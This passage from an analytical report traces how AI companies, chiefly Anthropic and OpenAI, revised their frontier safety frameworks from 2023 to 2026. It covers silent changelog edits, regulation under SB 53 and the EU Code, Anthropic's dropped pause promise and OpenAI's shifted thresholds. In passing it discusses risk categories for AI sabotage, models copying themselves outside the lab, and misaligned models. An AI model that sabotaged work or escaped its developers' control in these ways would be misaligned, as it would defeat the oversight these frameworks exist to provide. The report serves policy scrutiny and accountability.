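Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. In decoupling, an organization displays a policy that its work does not follow. Under structural secrecy, the people who wrote the changelogs wouldn't have known about everything their colleagues had changed, so they should have missed changes in both directions equally. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 54 tightened commitments came with an account, and just two of those were OpenAI's. The significance test (p = 0.022) treats each change as independent, although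 changes in the same revision share a changelog. Zhu doesn't infer an intent to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be keener to talk about the new safeguards they have built.

Revisions with longer explanations did not necessarily have lower failure rates on the strict test. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the revision's 86 material changes failed. Google DeepMind covered version 3.1 in 358 words, and that revision had the lowest failure rate of all. The rate was 61% for revisions whose accounts listed changes as separate items and 70% for those explained in prose, but with only eight revisions this difference could easily be chance.

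A redline is a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic is the only company that publishes them, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, someone relying only on Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of them. But a redline also marks trivial edits, and it doesn't show what effect an edit has. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not say in anything it published whether the commitment had become stricter or looser.

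The count of 480 changes also excludes edits that companies made without a new version number. Meta's altered version 1.1, from March 2025, contained two such edits that were material, one of which narrowed the range of models the framework covered.

### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who coded the records. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with a first pass through all 710, and Zhu then reviewed 244 individually. To test the result, Zhu had the model repeat the task three times and re-examined the 249 records on which any repeat disagreed. New instances of the model then coded those 249 without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

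This process lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because Zhu had reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a changelog line must be to count as pointing to a change.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty records. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which way commitments had moved, so the finding that most edits loosened a promise looks fairly solid. They agreed much less on whether the company had announced a change. Their scores on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, were 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate. Even so, the two models' strict rates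 for the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

All of these coders except Zhu were Claude models, and Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 480 changes. There is no sign that this skewed the results, but it would be worth having other people, or at least another company's model, check them. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about what the coding would show.

Nobody has applied the same method to, say, banks' risk policies or hospitals' safety rules, so we also don't know whether 64% is unusually high or whether any organization's changelog would show a similar rate if examined this closely.

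### Which of the changes might concern goals

Zhu sorted the commitments into nine categories. We roughly matched these to the five layers of a framework, but Zhu did not design the categories to separate goals from methods.

| Layer | Zhu's categories | Material changes |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | Scope of testing (30), method (65), outside involvement (20) | 115 |
| Capability threshold | Trigger and threshold | 69 |
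| Consequence | Consequence of a result | 60 |
| Accepted risk | None | not counted separately |
| Justifying assumption | None | not counted separately |
| Procedure and safeguards outside these layers | Governance (86), other safeguards (69), disclosure (47), security (34) | 236 |

Triggers and consequences make up 129 of the 480 changes, or 27%, and the other categories make up 351. The share of changes that concern goals could be higher or lower than 27%, because these categories don't separate goals from methods. A lab can move a threshold because it has learned that its old test was misleading, as Larkfield did when volunteers kept failing at one indispensable step. That change of method would be counted among the 129. If Larkfield cut its outside team's time from 200 hours to 20 because it was willing to accept more risk, that change of goal would be counted among the 351, under safeguards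 or outside involvement.

The counts are most likely to miss changed assumptions. Zhu leaves out descriptions of the risks and statements about other companies, so a lab could rewrite its whole case for accepting a certain level of danger without adding to the total. A new assumption shows up only when it alters a commitment, as in a competitor clause, which Zhu's coding rules put under consequences. The 27% gives us at most a list of 129 edits to check for changed goals, and that list may be incomplete.

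Companies were a little more open about changes to triggers and consequences than about other changes. We calculate from Zhu's figures that 56% of the changes to triggers and consequences were silent on the strict reading, compared with 68% of the others. Zhu did not test differences between categories, and this one may be due to chance.

### Few frameworks say how much risk is acceptable

Most companies never clearly stated how much risk they accept, so a better coding scheme would not solve the whole problem. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One criterion was whether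 the company had defined the most risk it is willing to accept, and every company scored below 25% on defining this in terms that outsiders could verify. Companies tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count, so a company can accept more risk without changing what its framework says about accepted risk.

Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and the scores are low partly because the field is young. But a company that copied its peers' best answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so known solutions could make up much of the shortfall.

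The scores measure what companies wrote down. A well-defined threshold earns credit even if it is far too high to catch a dangerous model, and a company with good practices but a vague document scores badly. Small differences in rank probably mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, an assessment that looked beyond the frameworks, put Meta far behind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

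Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, so the researchers could compare scores between versions. Some of both companies' scores fell because firm commitments had become discretionary or precise definitions had become general. The researchers argue that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening without a changelog and reasons, and they do not conclude that either company had become less careful. They contrast these revisions with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came out too late for them to score. Anthropic removed its promises to pause unilaterally but explained why at length.

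A lab's reasons for a revision can show whether it re-examined its goal, and a complete list of changes lets us check whether those reasons cover what it changed. Anthropic gave extensive reasons for version 3.0 but no complete list of changes. For smaller revisions, it published redlines, which show every change but don't include the reasons.

### What the law requires when a lab revises its framework

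Two laws now require companies to explain their revisions. One is California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't define that phrase, so developers have some room to decide which edits need justifying.

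California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to make promises that are easier to keep. Like the Seoul commitments, the revision clause lets a company accept more risk if it publishes its reasons. The deadline for publishing them falls after the change, so they are weaker evidence of an inquiry than a review written beforehand.

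The European Union's rules go further. Its AI Act imposes duties on the providers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to attach a changelog to every update of their safety framework, describing "how and why" it has changed. They must also reassess the framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if something such as a near miss gives them reasonable grounds to think it is no longer adequate. The reassessment has to cover any times the company failed to follow its framework, and why.

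The Code also requires signatories to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. This comes closest to a legal duty to examine the goal itself, although each company proposes its own criteria. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta has not. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures beyond the scope of the Act. The Code's changelog duty therefore doesn't bind Meta, though the company published a changelog with its 2026 revision.

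The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these providers on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, and order a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could in principle object that a company's promises are inadequate, whereas California's attorney general enforces the promises the company has made.

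Neither law requires a company to list every commitment it changed. A justification can address the general thrust of a revision, and a changelog can say that the company has updated its security provisions without saying that it relaxed them. Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change and its direction, which a redline would satisfy. (A redline would still leave readers to work out some of the directions themselves, as the one for Anthropic's version 3.1 did.)

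Zhu also checked whether companies became more open after SB 53 took effect, and on these measures they did not. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. But the groups contain different companies, with OpenAI only in the earlier one and Meta, Microsoft and Naver only in the later one. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison is far too small to show the law's effect, and all five later revisions came before the Commission could enforce the European rules.

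The EU's AI Office can follow these changes more easily than outside researchers can, because signatories must give it unredacted access to each update within five business days of confirming it. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework with an itemized changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, the first three were no longer available on the site that hosts them. Readers therefore could not check the changelog against the earlier texts.

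## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its main safety policy online, so readers can follow a promise through all nine versions. This makes the policy easier to trace than the company's compliance framework. The promise to pause matters most because it shows what Anthropic was prepared to give up to limit catastrophic risk.

### The 2023 promise

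Anthropic built the first version of its policy, from September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 covered any model that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level required security measures before Anthropic could train such a model, and deployment measures before it could use or release one. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

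Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the matching safety requirements. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better techniques as well as more computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase before the danger point, so that a model was unlikely to pass that point between two tests.

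If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, the company could write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the danger was close, it would not resume until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

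Under the policy, Anthropic measured a model's risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models. Anthropic explained in a footnote that if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

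Anthropic presented all this as something it would do alone. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company described itself as "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect".

### The competitor clause of 2024

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* softened the policy's language. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement immediately, Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". For example, it might block some of the model's answers or move the weights to an isolated network.

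This was mostly a change of method, because the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the safeguards they replaced. If they could not, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable as that one until the required security was in place. However, the company's preparations for a pause became vaguer. It would "set expectations with internal stakeholders" instead of planning its finances around a pause.

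A footnote to the section on policy changes mattered more. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

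Under this competitor clause, other companies' models could now make a risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, which reversed the reasoning of the 2023 footnote. By our test, this changed a goal, because it altered the assumption that justifies the accepted risk. Anthropic presented no inquiry to support the change. The changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven notable changes but not this clause, and Anthropic introduced the list by saying it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

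The two revisions of 2025 were much smaller. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It considered this requirement needlessly complicated and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In May 2025, the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to get it by tricking a model than by stealing one. But Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who has worked mainly on the policy since January 2025, later wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that stopping sophisticated technical employees would have been unrealistic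 in the time available. Removing the protection was a change of method if it was unnecessary, but if it was merely too hard to provide, Anthropic accepted more risk. Both may be true, so this revision is best left unclassified.

### What version 3.0 kept of the pause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists two sets of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first summarizes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic believes would keep catastrophic risk low if everyone followed them. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

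Anthropic's own plan differs most from its recommendation for the industry on AI that dramatically speeds up research. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies, improve its attacks on its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. The company could complete all of these substantial tasks without reaching the level of safety it recommends.

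In an appendix, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then match their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.

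If a competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic about the same, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. The company does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the case that originally worried it. Karnofsky thought the appendix's benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small, partly because it is hard to know what competitors' models can do or how well they are protected.

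### What else Anthropic removed and added

The rewrite changed much more than the pause.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Theft of weights by states | ASL-4 security, at minimum, once AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | Recommendation for the industry |
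| AI that can replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable | No threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Same thresholds as chemical and biological weapons | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Ongoing assessment, without a threshold | No separate category |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | New threshold |
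| Overall risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Future safeguards | ASL-4 details to follow | Public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic offers to the public, along with internal models that pose significant additional risk. In each report, the company must judge the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. It may conclude that AI poses a high risk across the industry but that its own contribution is small. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The Trust is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

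Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic decides whether a model is capable enough to trigger the requirement.

The Roadmap's goals are public, but Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the people it pays to report such flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that non-binding goals can lead to safety work. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately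 confident of reaching, and it judged the result itself.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it credited the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters against dangerous requests and prompting other labs to adopt similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also expected the thresholds to produce agreement about when AI had become dangerous, and this mostly hadn't happened.

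Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. The company had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But because it was uncertain about the risk, its case for asking governments and rivals to do the same was weak, and governments had become more interested in competition and growth.

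The company also doubted that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

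Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 according to GovAI, gave a somewhat different explanation. He wrote that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He didn't regard the poor prospects for regulation as new. His main complaint was that the old policy had design flaws, which were getting worse.

One flaw in the policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to recognize danger. If the company concluded that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

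Anthropic's update log lends this some support. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped full replacement of an entry-level researcher as a capability threshold. An outsider might reasonably suspect that Anthropic removed the test because it was inconvenient. But Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed much of the same danger, even though it had concluded that the policy didn't require the report.

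Karnofsky also thought the old targets had distorted the company's priorities. The policy emphasized theft of model weights, so staff worked hard on measures such as limiting how quickly data could leave the network. He worried that they had neglected less glamorous improvements that would have protected against many kinds of attack. ASL-3 had worked best where the goal was demanding but achievable. For ASL-4, he saw no plausible way to stop state-backed thieves in time without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions with much the same effect.

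He thought such a pause would probably backfire, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity and policymakers who saw no convincing evidence of danger would conclude that Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He did not rule out a unilateral pause under other circumstances, but he objected to promising one in advance, without knowing what the evidence and the politics would be.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

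Many people had taken the old promise literally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, who said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty beforehand.

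In response to this kind of criticism, Karnofsky said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He also accepted that the policy had easily given the impression of a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

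Karnofsky's defence works better for the 2024 version than for the original. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and METR's proposal included an escape clause about reckless competitors. Anthropic's first version had only the much narrower emergency clause, and its footnote ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse. Anthropic also wrote in 2023 that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests. Karnofsky says he always expected the policy to change a great deal, but he was not at Anthropic when it made the promise, so his expectations are weak evidence of what the company had led others to believe.

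Even so, Anthropic withdrew its promise when keeping it began to look burdensome, which is not quite the same as breaking it. The policy set out how Anthropic could amend it, and the company changed the rule openly before reaching the point at which, by its own account, the rule would have forced it to stop. People who had relied on the promise lost much the same thing as if Anthropic had broken it. Karnofsky responds that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other labs would have learned that they could drop a commitment as soon as it hurt them.

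Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, disliked the update at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought that without the pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought the world would lose a useful warning, because a company that stops work attracts far more attention than one that publishes a worrying report. They feared other labs would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

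They nevertheless saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency, which was the option they preferred. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards, and that no other frontier lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

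But Anthropic had other choices. Williams and Freund themselves suggested that it could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They were less troubled by the loss of the commitment to pause partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry it out. Someone who had expected the company to keep its word would consider the loss much greater.

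### Whether the goal changed

Suppose Anthropic is about to train a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. A foreign state wants to steal it, Anthropic can't yet stop that state, and a rival with worse security is close behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause. Under version 2.2, it would either pause or invoke the competitor clause while acknowledging the danger and lobbying the government. Under version 3.0, it may go ahead without invoking any exception, as long as it reports on the risk and, if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the rival, gets the additional approvals.

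Version 3.0 changes the policy's safety goal. Anthropic is now willing to create risks that it would once have stopped work to avoid, and it no longer promises the same sacrifice of time and revenue. We can't say how much more risk it accepts, because it never defined "acceptable" risk with a number. The new reports, the Roadmap and the outside reviews change its methods and may make the company safer in practice, but they don't replace the limit that Anthropic removed.

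Anthropic used to hold itself to an acceptable level of risk from its own models, usually regardless of what other developers did. It now judges that risk partly by what would happen if it paused, which is a new assumption about when risk is justified. Anthropic would probably object that it has only changed its way of making the world safer, since a pause could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of AI development.

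The policy also changed less abruptly than the reaction suggests. The 2024 competitor clause already included the new assumption as an exception. As GovAI explains, under the old policy Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Version 3.0 comes much closer to double-loop learning than the 2024 change did. Anthropic explained the change in public more fully than most organizations do when they change their minds about something so important. It identified the old assumption, described what had gone wrong and explained why it preferred the new one. Karnofsky published answers to a long list of objections, some of which he had heard while circulating drafts.

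Most of the evidence concerns how hard the old policy was to follow and how it distorted the company's judgments. The case for version 3.0 depends on Anthropic preventing more catastrophic risk by staying at the frontier than it adds by continuing, but neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky estimated these amounts. A critic could accept everything Karnofsky wrote about perverse incentives and still think that Anthropic should stop when it cannot make a model safe.

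It is less clear that Anthropic's goal in practice changed in February 2026. Karnofsky did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. If he was right about Anthropic, his employer, the old promise was espoused theory, and the rewrite brought the written policy closer to the rules the company already followed.

### How the thresholds moved

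Anthropic has published four more versions since the rewrite. The most important edits concern the point at which AI speeds up AI research, which Anthropic has now defined in several ways.

Version 2.0 set the threshold at either of two abilities: fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defined the acceleration with a calculation. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and improvements after training about 3 times. Multiplying these gives the yearly growth in effective compute:

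4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Two years of such progress would be 35 × 35, or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. A model would cross the threshold if the company observed or projected that much growth within one year.

Version 2.1 split the two abilities into separate thresholds, with stronger safeguards for the acceleration threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this arrangement. Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and kept a shorter form of the higher one, which a model reaches if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged that adding earlier thresholds that were easier to measure might be sensible.

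Readers found the new wording ambiguous. It could mean that AI had doubled researchers' productivity, or that AI's capabilities were improving twice as fast. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic chose the second meaning. This is probably the harder condition to meet, since progress also depends on computing power, which doesn't double when researchers' productivity does. But it is closer to the original calculation, so Anthropic had good grounds for calling the edit a clarification. The same version states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not restore its old duty to pause.

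Anthropic has also changed its threshold for the most dangerous chemical and biological weapons. In version 2.1, the threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards. In version 3.0, it is significant help to threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, but only with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new threshold covers less powerful groups but requires a much worse potential outcome. The safeguards are more clearly weaker, as Anthropic now promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to such a weapon.

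In May 2026, Anthropic revised this threshold again in version 3.3, "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic doesn't say in its log entry whether the new definition would cover more models or fewer, so the entry alone is not enough to classify the change.

Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This does not change how much risk Anthropic accepts, but it makes it harder for the company's executives to be the only judges of that risk. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the basic structure of version 3.0, including the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors.

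### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold for automated research and disclosed this in the filing for its planned stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had first warned it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

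A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, these statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had meanwhile found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

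Relying on a forecast makes sense when the danger is acceleration, since a company that waits for proof may have little time left to prepare. It also avoids some of the pressure Karnofsky described, because Anthropic doesn't have to show that any particular model is dangerous. But it makes the finding harder for outsiders to check, and they can't tell from the conclusion alone how large or certain the expected acceleration was.

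Under version 3.0, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the plan for security research, logging, model assessments and published reports. The company had started some of this work long before November. It launched its ambitious security projects by April and met its goal for finding flaws in its chemical and biological safeguards in October. The outside review is required only for a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, so a forecast about future models alone may not trigger it.

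The appendix on competitors could require more, because it applies even when Anthropic is only about to develop a highly capable model. But reaching that threshold obliges the company to stop training or releasing models only if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors could contain the risk. Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). It also plans to have a policy on the pace of development by mid-January (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

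Under the old policy, the November finding would have required Anthropic to hold back unless it had met the policy's security standard in time or invoked its competitor clause. Version 2.2 called for at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop state-level thieves, once AI could dramatically accelerate progress. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing or slowing to a similar degree. Anthropic had removed the requirement to hold back less than nine months before the finding.

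## Successive frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic explained at length why it gave up its promise to pause. The other five labs explained their revisions briefly or not at all, so we have to compare the old and new wording to work out what changed. OpenAI made its biggest changes in April 2025, when it replaced the beta version of its framework with version 2.

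### The release rule OpenAI dropped

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated every model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It rated each model both with and without safeguards, using the same tests. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or lower.

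In the weapons area, a model was rated medium if it could help existing experts make a known weapon, and high if it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. The release rule capped the risk that remained after OpenAI added its safeguards. OpenAI (2025) repeated the rule in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

Two months later, the company dropped it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company release a model that reaches the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses the safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision.

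OpenAI's old framework limited releases to models rated medium risk or lower with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could already release a model rated high without safeguards if the safeguards lowered its rating to medium. Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, having previously ruled out anything above medium.

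OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model, an approach it called "flawed" in its changelog. The criticism is fair, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may do badly on such a test even though a determined attacker could get around the refusals. The test also can't measure safeguards outside the model, such as identity checks or staff who investigate suspicious accounts. OpenAI now compiles a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches safeguards to each one and records how well they work.

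This is a better method, but OpenAI could have adopted it and kept its limit on risk by requiring each Safeguards Report to show that the remaining risk was no worse than medium. Instead it deleted the low and medium levels. It explained that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, but medium had been the limit for every release.

"Sufficiently minimize" could be stricter or looser than the old ceiling, so the new release rule is best left unclassified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, makes the related point that OpenAI says little about how confident it must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

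### Thresholds that moved in both directions

OpenAI also redefined the thresholds themselves. The table compares the wording for some of the abilities that worried it most.

| Ability | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws of every severity without human help | Critical if it works across all software projects | Critical if it works in many hardened, real-world critical systems | Stricter |
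| Helping anyone at all make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Looser |
| Helping an expert develop a new biological or chemical threat | High, or Critical if the threat is highly dangerous | Critical if the threat is highly dangerous, otherwise no threshold | Looser |
| Doing AI research without people | Critical if fully autonomous | Critical if better than human scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time | Looser |
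| Surviving and copying itself outside the lab | Critical | No threshold | Looser |

The stricter wording on software flaws may have mattered in practice. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. Astra might have stayed below Critical under the 2023 wording, which required success across all software projects. (Both versions also had a second test, which a model could meet by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.)

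The clearest loosening is in OpenAI's rules for models that could help people make known weapons. In 2023, OpenAI rated a model Critical if it could help anyone make one, and had to lower the model's risk to High before developing it further. In 2025, the company reserved Critical for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent", which excludes most help with known weapons. It may now keep developing such a model under security controls, and release it once the safeguards are sufficient.

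OpenAI announced its new definition of Critical but gave no evidence that putting known weapons within everyone's reach was less dangerous than it had thought. By our test, it now accepts more risk during development. The increase may be modest, because most people can't misuse a model that OpenAI hasn't released, and the company still requires security against theft at the High level.

Version 2 moved self-copying, along with nuclear and radiological weapons, into a new group of "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI said that its threat models for self-copying were not mature enough, and that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. These are reasonable points about measurement, but they don't show that the dangers are small. Without thresholds, no stated level of either ability requires OpenAI to hold a model back, though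 it may make self-copying a full category later.

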